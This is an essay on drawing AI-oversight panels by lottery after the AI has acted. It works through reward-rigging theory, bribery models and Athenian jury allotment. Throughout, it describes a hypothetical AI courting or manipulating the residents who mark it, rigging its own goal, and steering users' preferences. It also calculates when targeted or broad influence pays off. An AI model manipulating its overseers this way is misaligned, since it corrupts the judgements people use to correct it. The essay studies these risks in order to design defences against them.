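# Drawing the deciders by lot after an AI has acted: can it stop the AI cultivating the people who set its mandate?

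## Why an AI might cultivate the people who decide its mandate

The late draw is a proposed safeguard for cases in which people decide what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should do, or judge what it has done. A lottery picks these people only after the AI has finished the actions that could influence them, to keep it from knowing whose good opinion would benefit it. Filling offices and panels by lot, known as sortition, was common in ancient Athens and in the city republics of medieval and Renaissance Italy, and it survives in the trial jury.

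Suppose a city lets an AI decide how to divide its transport budget for a year between resurfacing roads, running buses, and installing lifts and ramps at stations. In December a panel of residents meets, gives the year a mark and sets the priorities for the next year. Those priorities are part of the AI's mandate. A mandate is what a group of people has authorised an AI to do, or the standard by which they judge what it did. The residents whose vote settles the mandate are the deciding panel, and everyone who could have sat on it is the pool.

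Suppose the city has trained the AI to earn the best marks it can, this year and in later ones. Resurfacing roads is easy because the crews know the work and the results show within weeks, so the AI can expect nine out of ten from a panel that cares most about smooth roads. A dependable night bus to the outer estates is hard to provide, and a panel that cares most about night buses will probably give it a four. Moving the panel's preference from buses to roads is then worth five marks a year to the AI, even though the bus service doesn't improve. The AI needs no malice to try this, because a system that searches for whatever raises its marks will find that it can change residents' preferences as well as timetables and road surfaces. If the city publishes the panel's names in January, the AI can easily influence the members by repairing potholes on their streets, answering their complaints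 within the hour and sending them cheerful reports about the roads they drive on.

### Marks and yardsticks

The December panel judges the AI's past conduct and sets its next mandate, and the two results should depend on the AI to different degrees. The mark for the past year should depend on what the AI did, but the standard used to decide that mark should not. If night buses were the priority in January, the AI should not be able to earn a better mark in December by persuading the judges that roads had been the priority all along, or by making them fond of it.

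When the panel sets next year's priorities, there is no past conduct to reward, so a pull towards whatever is easy to deliver only harms the residents. But a resident may also change their mind for a good reason, such as learning over the year, perhaps from the AI's own figures, that the night buses run empty. Telling this kind of informing from cultivation is hard, perhaps impossible in many cases, and part of the appeal of a late draw is that nobody has to do it. The draw doesn't restrict what the AI tells residents, but it prevents the AI from knowing in advance which of them will be on the panel.

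Knowing who will decide matters for only some kinds of influence. Targeted influence is effort directed at particular people because they will decide or are likely to, such as repairing the road outside a panel member's home. Broad influence shifts opinion across the whole pool, whoever the lottery picks. Examples include a year of citywide announcements about smooth roads, or a habit of reporting road repairs in detail while leaving bus delays to an appendix. Hiding the deciders' names makes targeted influence harder but does not, by itself, limit broad influence.

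### When an agent can rig its own goal

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalises this worry. It studies an agent that is still learning its reward function, the rule that scores outcomes and so defines its goal, while acting to maximise it. This design is useful because agents often satisfy the goal their designers wrote down in a way nobody wanted, and a person who gives feedback during operation can correct the mistake. But the feedback then becomes something for the agent to optimise as well.

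Their running example is a child who cannot choose between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer decides the goal. Banking is the easier goal, with success worth 10, compared with 1 for medicine. Whether this is a sound way to learn a goal depends on what the parents would say.

Suppose the parents agree, but the child does not know what they agree on. Whichever parent it asks, it learns an answer that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. Facts that the agent cannot change determine the reward function, or at least the probability of each candidate, and the agent's observations are only evidence about those facts.

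If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. This process is riggable, meaning its expected result depends on how the agent acts.

An unriggable process is one whose expected result stays the same whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenced. If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the child's choice of parent doesn't change the expected result. But when the parents disagree, the career depends on which one the child asks. A chess example shows why this matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the goals so that it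 is rewarded if the opponent wins. Either way, its goal has a one-half chance of being a win for white, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Riggable processes can also make an agent waste effort. If the child loses 1 point for asking its mother, whichever career it ends up with, it still asks her, because banking scores 9 after the penalty and medicine scores 1. The penalty is a pure loss by both standards. An AI that paid for a publicity campaign out of the transport budget would be doing the same thing, because the money would buy neither roads nor buses, but the AI would gain more from the easier mandate than it lost on the campaign. The researchers also simulated the family on a small grid. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It stayed half-and-half uncertain and went straight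 to the banker's money, which scored 4.9 under that uncertainty and −0.1 by the doctor's standard, which it would have been given if it had asked. The equivalent in the city would be an AI that finds reasons to postpone a consultation whose answer it can foresee.

Whether an agent can influence its own goal can depend on when the goal is written. Suppose a new agent is told to pursue a goal that somebody wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. If the agent properly obeys, the process that determines its goal is uninfluenceable. If it is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the goal itself. The process is uninfluenceable again if the agent must pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a message in the envelope,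 but the message gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

The December panel, like an envelope to be filled in later, makes its decision after the AI has started work, and that delay is a risk whoever decides. The city could fix its priorities before the AI starts, but it would then have to foresee a great deal and could not use what residents learn during the year. Armstrong and colleagues concede that uninfluenceable processes require people to work out much in advance, while a process that humans can modify as it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". The civic counterpart of the third envelope is the set of priorities that residents would have chosen had the AI never run the budget. Nobody can poll residents in that hypothetical city, so someone would have to estimate their views, and the AI could gain by influencing the estimate. The panel cannot give its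 verdict on past conduct any earlier, because the year has to happen first.

### Keeping the decision late and the deciders unknown

With a late draw, the decision still comes after the AI has acted, but nobody knows beforehand who will make it. The AI runs the budget until December, then the city draws a panel from its adult residents, and the panel hears the evidence and votes. During the year the AI can still repair a particular resident's street, but that resident will probably not be on the panel. How much less the AI gains from courting one person depends on the sizes of the pool and the panel.

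In the family example, the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Suppose a coin toss decides which parent answers, after the child has finished acting. Each career is then equally likely however the child behaves, so the process is unriggable. Now suppose the child can spend the day trying to change its parents' minds. If it knew the father would answer, it could persuade him to say "banker" and be sure of the benefit. With the coin, persuading him makes a difference only if the coin picks him. But it still raises the chance of "banker" from half to certainty, so the process is riggable again, though the child gains less from the effort. A late draw can likewise reduce what the AI gains from cultivating people in the city, but it cannot make the mandate uninfluenceable as long as the AI can change opinions in the pool.

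It also works only under certain conditions. The pool has to be large. If the city drew its panel from the thirty people who attend every transport meeting, the AI could cultivate all thirty, and hiding which of them will serve would achieve little. The draw also has to be unpredictable. A machine that looks fair is not enough, because any clue that some residents are likelier to be drawn lets the AI concentrate on them. Finally, nothing may influence the panel during the exposure time, the interval between the draw and the vote when the members are known and others can approach them. This is hard to ensure with an AI that never stops running, because it still has to manage the buses in the week the panel sits, and the panel will probably want figures that only the AI holds.

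The political theorists Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone set a similar condition for human officials in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* (2013). Outside interests can corrupt an office by influencing who gets it, or by bribing or threatening whoever does. A lottery prevents the first. In their account, it protects against bribes and threats only if the people selected take office immediately and someone either sequesters them or controls or monitors access to them.

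### The blind break

Oliver Dowlen gives the fullest account of what a lottery contributes here. His *The Political Potential of Sortition* (2008) identified the defining feature of every lottery as the "blind break", a zone at the centre of the procedure that shuts out all rational activity. People have reasons for holding a lottery and for deciding who may enter it, but reasons play no part in who is drawn. In *Sorting Out Sortition* (2009), he argued that the blind break is the main benefit sortition offers a political community, because it protects the public selection of office holders from manipulation for private or partisan ends.

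The blind break excludes good reasons for choosing someone along with bad ones. The city's lottery cannot favour residents whom the AI has befriended, but it also cannot favour the retired bus engineer or the wheelchair user who knows which station lifts are always broken. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how easily the AI could corrupt the good reasons. A rule that preferred well-informed residents would be attractive if the AI did not help inform them, but in this city it supplies most of the information.

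Keith Sutherland, a publisher and writer on sortition, objected in *The Blind Break and the Invisible Hand, Part 1* (2013) that the blind break can protect the integrity of any political system, democratic or otherwise. Peter Stone, the third of the Dublin theorists, replied in the comments that every defence of lotteries depends on outside values. He added that Sutherland's favourite use of them, to assemble a body that resembles the population, would serve an aristocracy equally well if only aristocrats were in the draw. Both points seem right, and they apply to the city. A late draw among road contractors would hide the deciders just as thoroughly, but it would produce a contractors' mandate. The resemblance Sutherland cares about also requires a large panel. Delannoi and his co-authors put the ideal at several hundred members, so a panel of twelve could prevent an AI from predicting the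 deciders but still represent the city poorly.

Sutherland's other objection is that a lottery's protection is temporary. In his review of Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), he cited Stone's admission that this protection "does not last once the officials are identified and reachable", and that it covers only the stages of a decision before the result of the draw is known. This is a serious weakness for a legislature chosen by lot, whose members would serve for a long time with no party discipline, manifesto or re-election to restrain them. Sutherland concluded that they should do no more than vote in secret. The late draw uses Stone's limit as a design rule. If a lottery protects only what comes before it, the AI's whole year of work should come before the draw, and as little as possible should come after.

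The closest everyday comparison to a late draw is the spot check. Buchstein (2019), in *Democracy and lottery*, counts tax audits, doping tests and food inspections among the uses of chance against corruption, because people who cannot tell whether or when a closer check will come have a reason to follow the rules throughout. Under a late draw, the AI knows that someone will check its work but not who. An athlete can be safe from a random doping test by staying clean. An AI that cannot tell whom to court can still improve its ratings by running better buses, but it can also try to change the whole city's opinion.

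## What a late draw does to the incentive: a worked model

A simple model gives the size of the effect. The city has a pool of $N$ adult residents and draws a panel of $k$ of them, where $k$ is odd so that the vote cannot tie. Each member votes to prioritize either roads or buses, and the majority wins. The AI gains $V$ more from a roads mandate than from a buses mandate, and it must spend $c$ to turn one supporter of buses into a supporter of roads. Both are in the same units, such as those of the transport budget. The model leaves out deliberation and sets the exposure time to zero, so members vote the way they leaned before the draw.

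### The value of one changed mind

One member's vote changes the result only if the other $k-1$ members split evenly. A voter in that position is pivotal. If each of the others favours roads with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance of an even split is

$$q=\binom{k-1}{(k-1)/2}\,p^{(k-1)/2}(1-p)^{(k-1)/2}.$$

On a named panel, changing one member's vote is therefore worth $Vq$ to the AI. Under a late draw, each resident has a $k/N$ chance of being on the panel, so changing one resident's mind is worth only $Vq \times k/N$.

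Suppose the stake is 1,000,000 units, the panel has 101 members, and the city's ten million people divide evenly between roads and buses. The other hundred members split fifty-fifty with a probability of about 0.08, so changing a named member's vote is worth about 80,000 units to the AI. A resident's chance of serving is roughly one in 99,000, so under a late draw, changing a resident's mind is worth about 0.8 units. If winning somebody over takes 50 units, by repairing a pothole early and answering a few complaints, it is worthwhile for the AI to court a named member but not a resident who might serve.

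The AI still gains from influencing people whenever changing a mind costs it less than 0.8. That threshold is low for a human lobbyist, but perhaps not for an AI. If a personal message costs 0.001 to write and changes one mind in a hundred, each changed mind costs 0.1, and the AI gains by writing to everyone.

*Election with Bribed Voter Uncertainty*, a 2018 paper on the computational side of bribery, contains a similar discount. Its briber pays for votes that may never count, because a bribed voter may stay at home for fear of getting caught, or officials may catch the voter and discard the ballot. In the city, the votes fail to count instead because most residents never sit on the panel.

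The late draw divides the value of changing each person's mind by $N/k$, but it also multiplies the number of people worth considering by $N/k$. A hundred and one members at 80,000 each and ten million residents at 0.8 each both come to about 8 million. (That is more than the whole stake, because each figure assumes that everybody else is still evenly divided.) The lottery therefore leaves the total value of influence about the same, but the AI has to change $N/k$ times as many minds to have the same effect on the panel.

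Economists who study rent-seeking, meaning effort spent on capturing a prize instead of creating anything, have found the same pattern. *The 2002 Winter Olympics scandal* (Amegashie, 2006) compares contests where competitors know who will sit on the awarding committee with contests where they don't. Hiding the committee's membership may reduce spending on each member, but it does not reduce total spending. In some cases even spending per member stays the same.

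### When a briber gives up

Hiding a committee can still deter people, despite Amegashie's result, and *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) works out when it does. In the model, an applicant gains $v$ if a project is approved. The project's value to society is equally likely to be anywhere between $-S$ and $S$. The experts who judge the project can see that value and care about it, but they also care about bribes, to an average degree $\mu$. The applicant can't see the value and promises bribes that are paid only if the project is approved.

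If the applicant knows which expert will decide, a bribe of $b$ raises the chance of approval from one half to $(S+\mu b)/2S$, and bribery is worth the money when $\mu$ is greater than $S/v$. If the expert is instead one of $N$ candidates and nobody outside knows which, the same total outlay has only one $N$th of the effect, so bribery is worthwhile only when $\mu/N$ is greater than $S/v$. In the numerical example, $\mu$ is 25 and $v$ equals $S$. With 25 or more candidates the applicant offers nothing, so a single anonymous expert is enough to prevent bribery. A committee whose names were public would need five members, all of whom had to agree, to prevent it.

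With fewer candidates, the applicant may go back to bribing. If it does, in the model it bribes all of them, never just a few likely ones in the hope that they are drawn. This case corresponds to the city that draws its panel from thirty regulars at transport meetings.

Name-Correa and Yildirim also found that it is best to announce the committee's size but conceal its members. If the size is secret too, whoever appoints the committee is tempted to save money by shrinking it, and the applicant can anticipate this. A city that fixes $k$ in its rules and draws the names in December follows their advice.

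### Three minds or five hundred

So far the model has covered changing one person's mind. To compare persuading a few well-chosen people with shifting opinion generally, suppose 48% of a town's 10,000 residents favour roads. If the town names a panel of 101 in January and 48 of its members favour roads, the AI is three votes short of a majority and can turn certain defeat into certain victory by changing three members' minds.

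Under a late draw the AI faces a panel whose make-up is itself a matter of chance. If a share $p$ of the pool favours roads, the probability that roads win is

$$P_k(p)=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

The formula adds up the chances of every panel with a majority for roads. It treats the members as independent draws, which is a good approximation when the panel is a small part of the pool. With 48% support and 101 members, roads win 34.3% of the time. If the AI wins over three people in town, support rises to 48.03% and the chance of winning rises by about 0.2 percentage points. If it wins over 500, support rises to 53% and the chance of winning to 72.7%.

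With a stake of 1,000,000, each of the three named members was worth about 333,000 to the AI. Under a late draw, each of the three townspeople is worth about 740 and each of the 500 about 770. No small group is worth singling out, and the AI should put about the same effort into changing any mind it can.

The fall from 333,000 to 740 is about 450-fold, but $N/k$ accounts for only a factor of 99. The remaining factor of about 4.5 arises because the AI doesn't know how the panel would vote. If the panel were already named, the AI could find out that it was exactly three votes short and win over only three more members. Before the draw, it can't know whether it will be three votes short or ten ahead, so much of its effort will turn out to be unnecessary or insufficient.

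A campaign aimed at everyone loses nothing in this way. Suppose a year of cheerful announcements raises support for roads from 48% to 53%. Panel members hear the announcements along with everyone else, so if the AI doesn't know how individual members lean, the campaign adds the same 38 points to its chances whether the town names the panel in January or in December. The campaign pays if it costs less than

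$$V\,[P_k(0.53)-P_k(0.48)],$$

which is about 384,000 here. The factor $k/N$ has dropped out. A larger pool may make a campaign more expensive, but it doesn't make the result any less valuable.

### Larger panels and the panel of one

With a panel of 1,001, the same shift from 48% to 53% raises the chance of a roads mandate from about 10% to 97%. (These figures assume independent draws. Because the panel is a tenth of the town, the exact figures are about 9% and 98%.) A large sample resembles the population it comes from, so a narrow lead in the pool almost always becomes a majority on the panel.

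The table compares the panel sizes. The two middle columns use the evenly divided city of ten million and a stake of 1,000,000, and the last column uses the binomial formula.

| Panel size | One changed vote, named panel | One changed mind, late draw | Chance of a roads mandate as support rises from 48% to 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 48% to 53% |
| 101 | 80,000 | 0.8 | 34% to 73% |
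| 1,001 | 25,000 | 2.5 | 10% to 97% |

Enlarging a named panel protects it, because each vote is less likely to be pivotal. Under a late draw, enlarging the panel makes each resident more worth courting, because the chance of serving rises in proportion to $k$ while the chance of being pivotal falls only roughly with the square root of $k$. If the whole town votes, there is no draw, and the AI needs exactly 201 changed minds, which it can seek among any of the residents.

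A panel of 101 resists a publicity campaign only because its result is noisy, and the noise weakens the effect of honest changes of opinion just as much, so the model does not show that small panels are better. A city that shrinks its panel to limit the AI's influence also makes the result depend more on luck. When 52% of the town wants buses, the smaller panel delivers a buses mandate about 66% of the time, compared with about 90% for the larger one.

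The extreme case is a panel of one, for which $P_1(p) = p$, so winning over 5% of the pool adds only five percentage points to the AI's chances. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders, 2010) discusses a rule of this kind called lottery voting, in which everybody votes and then one ballot, picked at random, decides. Because people vote before the draw, there is no exposure time. Drawing 101 ballots would also leave no exposure time, but the city would lose the panel's discussion of the evidence, which is much of the reason for having a panel.

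The economist Alan Lockard argued for lotteries on these grounds. In *Decision by Sortition* (2003), he compared plurality voting with a lottery in a standard model of rent-seeking, in which rivals spend money to win a prize, and found that the lottery reduces their spending. *Another Consideration in Minority Vote Dilution Remedies* (2006) explains why. In the model, each rival's spending rises in proportion to an exponent that measures how sharply a lead in votes turns into a win. This exponent is estimated at around 3 for plurality elections, and it is 1 for a lottery in which 51% of the votes gives a 51% chance of winning. If a given sum buys the same share of votes under both systems, the lottery should cut spending to about a third.

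A reduction of a third is much smaller than the 99,000-fold reduction for courting one resident of a large city, because Lockard's rivals are already campaigning to the whole electorate. A lottery can remove only their extra reward for crossing the 50% line.

### Why the process stays riggable

Let $p(a)$ be the share of the pool that favours roads after the AI has behaved in some way $a$. If $R_{\text{roads}}$ and $R_{\text{buses}}$ are the goals the panel can hand down, the expected goal is

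$$P_k(p(a))\,R_{\text{roads}}+\bigl[1-P_k(p(a))\bigr]R_{\text{buses}}.$$

A process is unriggable only if this expression is the same for every $a$. But $P_k(p)$ always rises with $p$, so if two ways of running the buses would leave different shares of residents in favour of roads, they also lead to different expected goals, and the process is riggable. This holds for panels and pools of any size.

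The proof also covers honest persuasion. If accurate figures on empty night buses change residents' minds, they also change $p$, so the process counts as rigged in the technical sense.

Armstrong and colleagues' test for riggability is yes-or-no, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is. It subtracts the expected goal under one policy from the expected goal under another, and any difference makes the process riggable. In the town of 10,000, the difference is about 0.002 of the distance between the two goals if the AI wins over three people, and 0.38 if it wins over 500. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether compromise processes could exist that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify while they run. A late draw from a large pool is a fair candidate when the AI's influence is targeted, but not when it is broad.

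Causal diagrams lead to the same conclusion. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents an agent's decision, the things it affects and its reward as points joined by arrows. It proves that the agent can have an incentive to control something, as a means to its reward, only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the reward. With a named panel, the path from the AI's conduct to its marks runs through the opinions of 101 people. Under a late draw it runs through the opinions of all ten million, since any of them might serve, so the AI may have a reason to influence more people. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot compare the strength of incentives, which is why the arithmetic is needed to show that the draw makes each path very weak.

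Their own remedy for manipulation removes the path from changed opinions to reward. A system that recommends posts can increase its reward by changing users' opinions if it is rewarded for their actual clicks, but not if it is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from their original preferences. The city could do something similar by modelling in January what residents want and marking the AI against that model in December.

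*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows the drawback of that. An agent that serves people's initial preferences has a reason to keep them as they are, which the paper calls "reward lock-in". In its example, a therapy chatbot's user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, and the chatbot encourages them even if the user would later have come to question them. If a city had loved its roads in January, an AI serving that preference would likewise have a reason to keep residents from changing their minds, which the late draw at least lets them do.

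### What the AI does instead

The best argument for a late draw concerns what the AI does once courting individuals is no longer worthwhile. In the earlier example of a city of ten million, winning over one person with a street repair costs 50. Suppose a new night bus would cost the AI 10,000 and would please 20,000 residents enough to change their votes on whatever the AI wants approved. The bus is worth about 16,000 to the AI, whether or not the panel's members are known, because on average 0.2 members of any panel will be among those residents.

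With a named panel, the AI can settle the vote by winning 51 members for 2,550, so the bus adds nothing. Under a late draw, the street repairs are worth 0.8 each and the bus is the better buy. The late draw is a real gain, because an AI that cannot know its judges does best by pleasing the whole pool, in many cases by running a decent service.

The same arithmetic limits the gain. If an advertising campaign wins the same 20,000 people for 5,000, the AI will prefer the campaign. It also has no incentive to consider how much a service matters to each person. A wheelchair user who depends on station lifts has one vote, as does someone who mildly dislikes potholes, and the AI gains most from whichever residents are cheapest to sway. A lottery pushes it to serve undecided people, who may not be those with the greatest need.

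There is also a case for judges whom everyone knows. In *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, Akkar (2025) models a committee that must approve or block a policy whose benefit is uncertain, and a lobbyist who wants approval either way. The lobbyist can influence the committee only by running a public test and disclosing whatever it finds. Members can then do their own research at their own expense. Akkar proves that the best rule gives the whole decision to the member who is hardest to convince. The lobbyist then has to supply enough evidence to satisfy her, so no member needs to do research. Good policies always pass, and bad ones pass no more often than under any other rule. The theorem covers rules that turn votes into probabilities, including picking one member's ballot at random, so that lottery does no better.

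The disagreement is about what the outsider can do. Akkar's lobbyist cannot repair anybody's street, flatter anybody or suppress an awkward result. The city's AI can do all of these, and a publicly known sole judge would be its easiest target. But if the city had independent auditors for its figures and some way to stop favours, it would gain less from hiding the judges, and it might do better with a demanding judge whom the AI had to convince openly.

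### Offers to whoever is drawn

The discount of $k/N$ assumes the AI pays to win people over before it knows whether they will serve. Suppose it instead promises in June that, if roads win, every member of the December panel will have their street resurfaced. It doesn't need to know their names, and it will owe only 101 resurfaced streets. The expected cost per resident falls by the same factor as the expected benefit, so the two discounts cancel.

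Name-Correa and Yildirim rule this out by assuming that the applicant has to pay everyone it approached, whether or not they sat on the committee, because no expert has a reason to admit being left out. That is plausible if membership stays secret permanently, but if the city publishes the panel's names after the vote, the AI can tell which of the people it approached served and are owed payment.

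The AI may have to pay very little to keep such promises if it can also see how people voted. Dal Bó (2007) showed that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes can control a committee at no cost. The outsider promises a large reward to anyone whose vote in favour is decisive. Each member then prefers to vote in favour, and the proposal wins by such a wide margin that no single vote is decisive and the outsider owes nothing.

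Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, find a related result for ordinary bribes. The cheapest strategy is to publicly offer small sums to a large majority of members, each of whom accepts because they expect the proposal to pass anyway. They also find that larger committees and open voting make capture cheaper, while a higher majority requirement and a diverse membership make it more expensive. This is a second reason, separate from publicity campaigns, to be careful about large panels.

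Keeping votes secret helps against all of these schemes. *B-Privacy* (2025) estimates how much a briber would need to spend to swing votes in which some voters carry more weight. In one case, a proposal put to holders of the cryptocurrency ApeCoin, the briber would have needed a larger budget if the organisers added noise to the published tally or announced only the winner than if they disclosed the full result. This suggests that the city should use a secret ballot and perhaps not publish the vote count, though residents may reasonably want to know whether the panel split 51 to 50.

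### Unequal chances and leaks

The fraction $k/N$ is correct only if everyone is equally likely to serve. In general, changing a person's mind is worth $Vq$ times that person's chance of being on the panel. If only one resident in fifty would accept an invitation, and the AI can tell which ones, the effective pool shrinks from ten million to 200,000, and changing the mind of someone in it is worth about 40 instead of 0.8. Chances are unequal in real lotteries too. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that groups differ in how often they decline, and *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes how people can sometimes raise their own chances by misreporting their traits.

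A draw that the AI can partly predict has the same effect. If a flaw in the random number generator narrowed the candidates to a thousand people, each would have a 10% chance of serving. Each person would then be worth about 8,000 to the AI, and repairing a thousand streets at 50 each would look attractive.

If the names come out before the vote, the value of a member's vote returns to 80,000. One way to keep the discount after the draw is to hide the real voters among decoys. *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* (2017) discusses a proposal by the cryptographer David Chaum for votes in which only a random sample of citizens takes part. All the other citizens receive ballots that look real but don't count, so a buyer cannot tell which votes are worth buying. Earlier work found that, under certain assumptions, decoys discourage a buyer with a limited budget. There is no obvious equivalent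 for a panel that meets in person for a weekend.

### When the panel meets again

The stake $V$ exists only because the AI expects to be marked again. An AI that cared only about one December's marking would have no interest in the following year's priorities, but it would still gain from changing the standard for the year just ended.

Carroll and colleagues give an example of how repetition creates the incentive. A recommendation system can choose whether to show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first showing earns the system a reward of −100. Once they have changed his outlook, each further showing earns +100. If the system is rewarded for Bob's reactions as they happen, its best policy over any run of more than two steps is to change his outlook. Shortening the period over which the system is rewarded removes some of these incentives, but the researchers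 warn that it can create others.

Repeated draws also shrink the discount. A resident whom the AI wins over this year may still favour roads in ten years, and each new draw is another chance for that resident to be picked. In the town of 10,000 with a panel of 101, a resident has a 1% chance of serving on any one panel. If the town draws a new panel every month, the chance of serving at least once in ten years is about 70%. With the same stake each time, a lasting change of mind is worth about 89,000 over those 120 panels, which is more than a single vote on one named panel. The late draw still hides which month a given resident will serve, but an AI building long-term goodwill has little need to know that.

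The damage is worse if panels overlap. Suppose that 50 of the 101 members stay on for a second year, to preserve experience, and the town draws the other 51 late. The AI knows who the 50 are all that year. If 24 of them favour roads, and 48% of the town does, roads have about a 29% chance of winning. If the AI persuades three more of the 50 to favour roads, the chance rises to about 61%. When the whole panel was new, persuading three townspeople added 0.2 percentage points.

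The town can avoid this by replacing every member each time. It can also bar past members from serving again, so that the AI gains nothing by courting people it has already met. A ban would hardly reduce the pool in a city of ten million, but a town of 10,000 that draws 101 people a month would run out of people in a little over eight years. Well before then, the AI would have a good idea of who was left.

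## Athens: jurors assigned to courts on the morning of the trial

Athens used something close to a late draw in its law courts for much of the fourth century BC. By about 330, a man who turned up for jury service in the morning did not know whether he would serve, in which court or on whose case, and he had usually voted by evening. The city had moved the draw closer to the trial in stages, as litigants found ways to bribe jurors.

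### Anytus and the predictable court

Each year Athens enrolled a pool of 6,000 jurors, chosen by lottery, probably from volunteers among the male citizens aged thirty and over (Lanni, 2026, *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury*). A private dispute typically went to 201 of them and a public case to 501 or more.

It is uncertain how these men came to sit in a particular court in the fifth century. The classicist Edwin Carawan (2015), in *Praxagora’s Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, draws on Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, whose chorus of jurors are old war comrades from neighbouring districts. He infers that groups of men who knew each other sat in the same court for long periods. If so, a litigant could find out well ahead who would judge him. Lanni believes that jurors queued at the courts and were seated in order until the benches were full. In that case, a litigant could at least tell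 his friends to come early to get seats on the jury.

Aristotle, in *The Athenian Constitution*, names the general Anytus as the first man to bribe a jury. When his enemies prosecuted him for losing the outpost of Pylos, he "escaped by bribing the jury". Papakonstantinou (2012), in *Jurors (dikastai) in Athenian Judiciary Binding Curses*, dates the trial to 409 BC and suggests that it may have helped persuade the city to stop assigning jurors to one court for the whole year. Aristotle was writing about eighty years later and gives no details, so nobody knows how many jurors Anytus paid. With a jury of 501, he would have needed at most 251 votes, and fewer bribes if some jurors already favoured him.

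### Letters drawn on the day

In Carawan's reconstruction, by the late 390s nobody knew which court a juror would sit in until the morning of the trial. Athens divided its citizens into ten tribes, and each tribe divided its jurors into ten sections, lettered from alpha to kappa. A yearly draw in local centres decided who would serve, and each man received the letter assigned to his district. On each court day, officials in the marketplace matched letters to courts by a simple lottery, so the men of a section still sat together.

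This hid the court from a briber, but jurors could still act after the letters were drawn. In Aristophanes' *Wealth*, of 388 BC, a slave jokes that everyone who often serves as a juror is eager to be enrolled under many letters. Carawan reads the joke as evidence that some men had obtained several tickets. If the draw sent section delta to a case where somebody was paying for votes, such a man could then produce a delta ticket and join that court.

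The remedy, on this account, was to draw men instead of letters. The city moved its allotment machines from the local centres to the marketplace, where each man had to present himself with his own tribe and the machine decided whether he sat. A spare ticket was then of little use. (The Praxagora of Carawan's title is the heroine of another comedy by Aristophanes, who plans to put the machines in the marketplace and use them to send people to dining halls.)

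Much of this is conjecture, which Carawan marks with "probably" and "evidently". Apart from *Wealth*, his main evidence for the move to the marketplace is two fragments from about 370 BC by the comic poet Euboulos. One lists allotment machines among the goods for sale in the marketplace. The other is a riddle about a statue that gives birth to men one at a time.

The broad sequence is better established. According to Papakonstantinou, most scholars agree that from the late fifth century the city assigned groups of jurors to courts by lot early on the day of the trial. It began to assign jurors individually a few decades later, perhaps as early as 378. Conover's *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms* (2014) gives similar dates and places the introduction of the allotment machines between 380 and 370.

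### One morning around 330 BC

Aristotle describes the mature procedure in detail. Suppose three courts of 500 are to sit, so each tribe must supply 150 men, and 300 men from one tribe turn up.

Each man has a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his deme (the local district where he is registered) and his section letter. He drops it into whichever of his tribe's ten chests bears that letter. A servant shakes the chests, and an archon, one of the city's nine chief magistrates, draws one ticket from each. The owner of each drawn ticket becomes the ticket-hanger for his section. He hangs up the section's tickets in a column and automatically serves as a juror. Aristotle says the ticket-hanger is chosen by lot because a permanent one might tamper with the results.

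Each tribe has two allotment machines with five columns apiece. The surviving machines are later stone slabs with rows of slots for the tickets and a tube for dice. Each row holds five tickets, one from each of five sections. Three hundred tickets fill sixty rows, and the archon needs half of them, so he mixes thirty white dice with thirty black ones, leaving aside a small adjustment for the ticket-hangers. The dice come out one at a time, and each decides whether the five men whose tickets are in a row all go to court (white) or all go home (black).

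Historians have generally assumed that the city assigned the section letters at random. Carawan (2016), in *Court reform, klērōtēria, and comic testimony*, argues that the letters originally followed the districts, to give each region a fair share of the seats. If he is right, neighbours tended to share a letter and therefore a column. Whether each of them served depended on a different die, so a group of friends could not expect the machine to pick them together.

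Each man chosen by the dice then draws a counter marked with the letter of a court from a vase, and the archon drops the man's ticket into the chest for that court. Aristotle says this makes it impossible for anyone to "collect the jurors of his choice" in one place. An attendant also gives the juror a staff in the colour painted over his court's door, so a man who slips into a different court will be carrying the wrong colour. Public servants carry the tickets to the courts, where officials later use them to call the jurors up for their pay.

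The city allots the presiding magistrates only when the courts are full. Two archons, chosen by lot, draw a court's colour from one box and a magistrate's name from another, so no magistrate can know beforehand which court he will have. The magistrates bring the cases with them, and Lanni notes that jurors typically do not know which case they will get. Each magistrate then draws the tickets of five jurors, one to run the water clock that times the speeches and four to count the votes. Aristotle says the draw is meant to stop anyone from tampering with these jobs beforehand.

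A court spent the whole day on a single public case. When the speeches ended, each juror received two bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem for the prosecutor and one with a solid stem for the defendant. He dropped the ballot he meant to count into a bronze urn and the other into a wooden one. He covered the stems with his fingers as he did this, so anyone who had paid for his vote could see him vote but couldn't tell which side he had chosen.

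The jurors voted straight after the speeches, without the discussion a modern panel would expect. In *Aristotle and the Law Courts*, Mirhady (2006) points out that Aristotle praised lawgivers for forbidding judges to confer, but cannot see how anyone enforced such a rule on a crowd of hundreds.

### Twelve men for every seat

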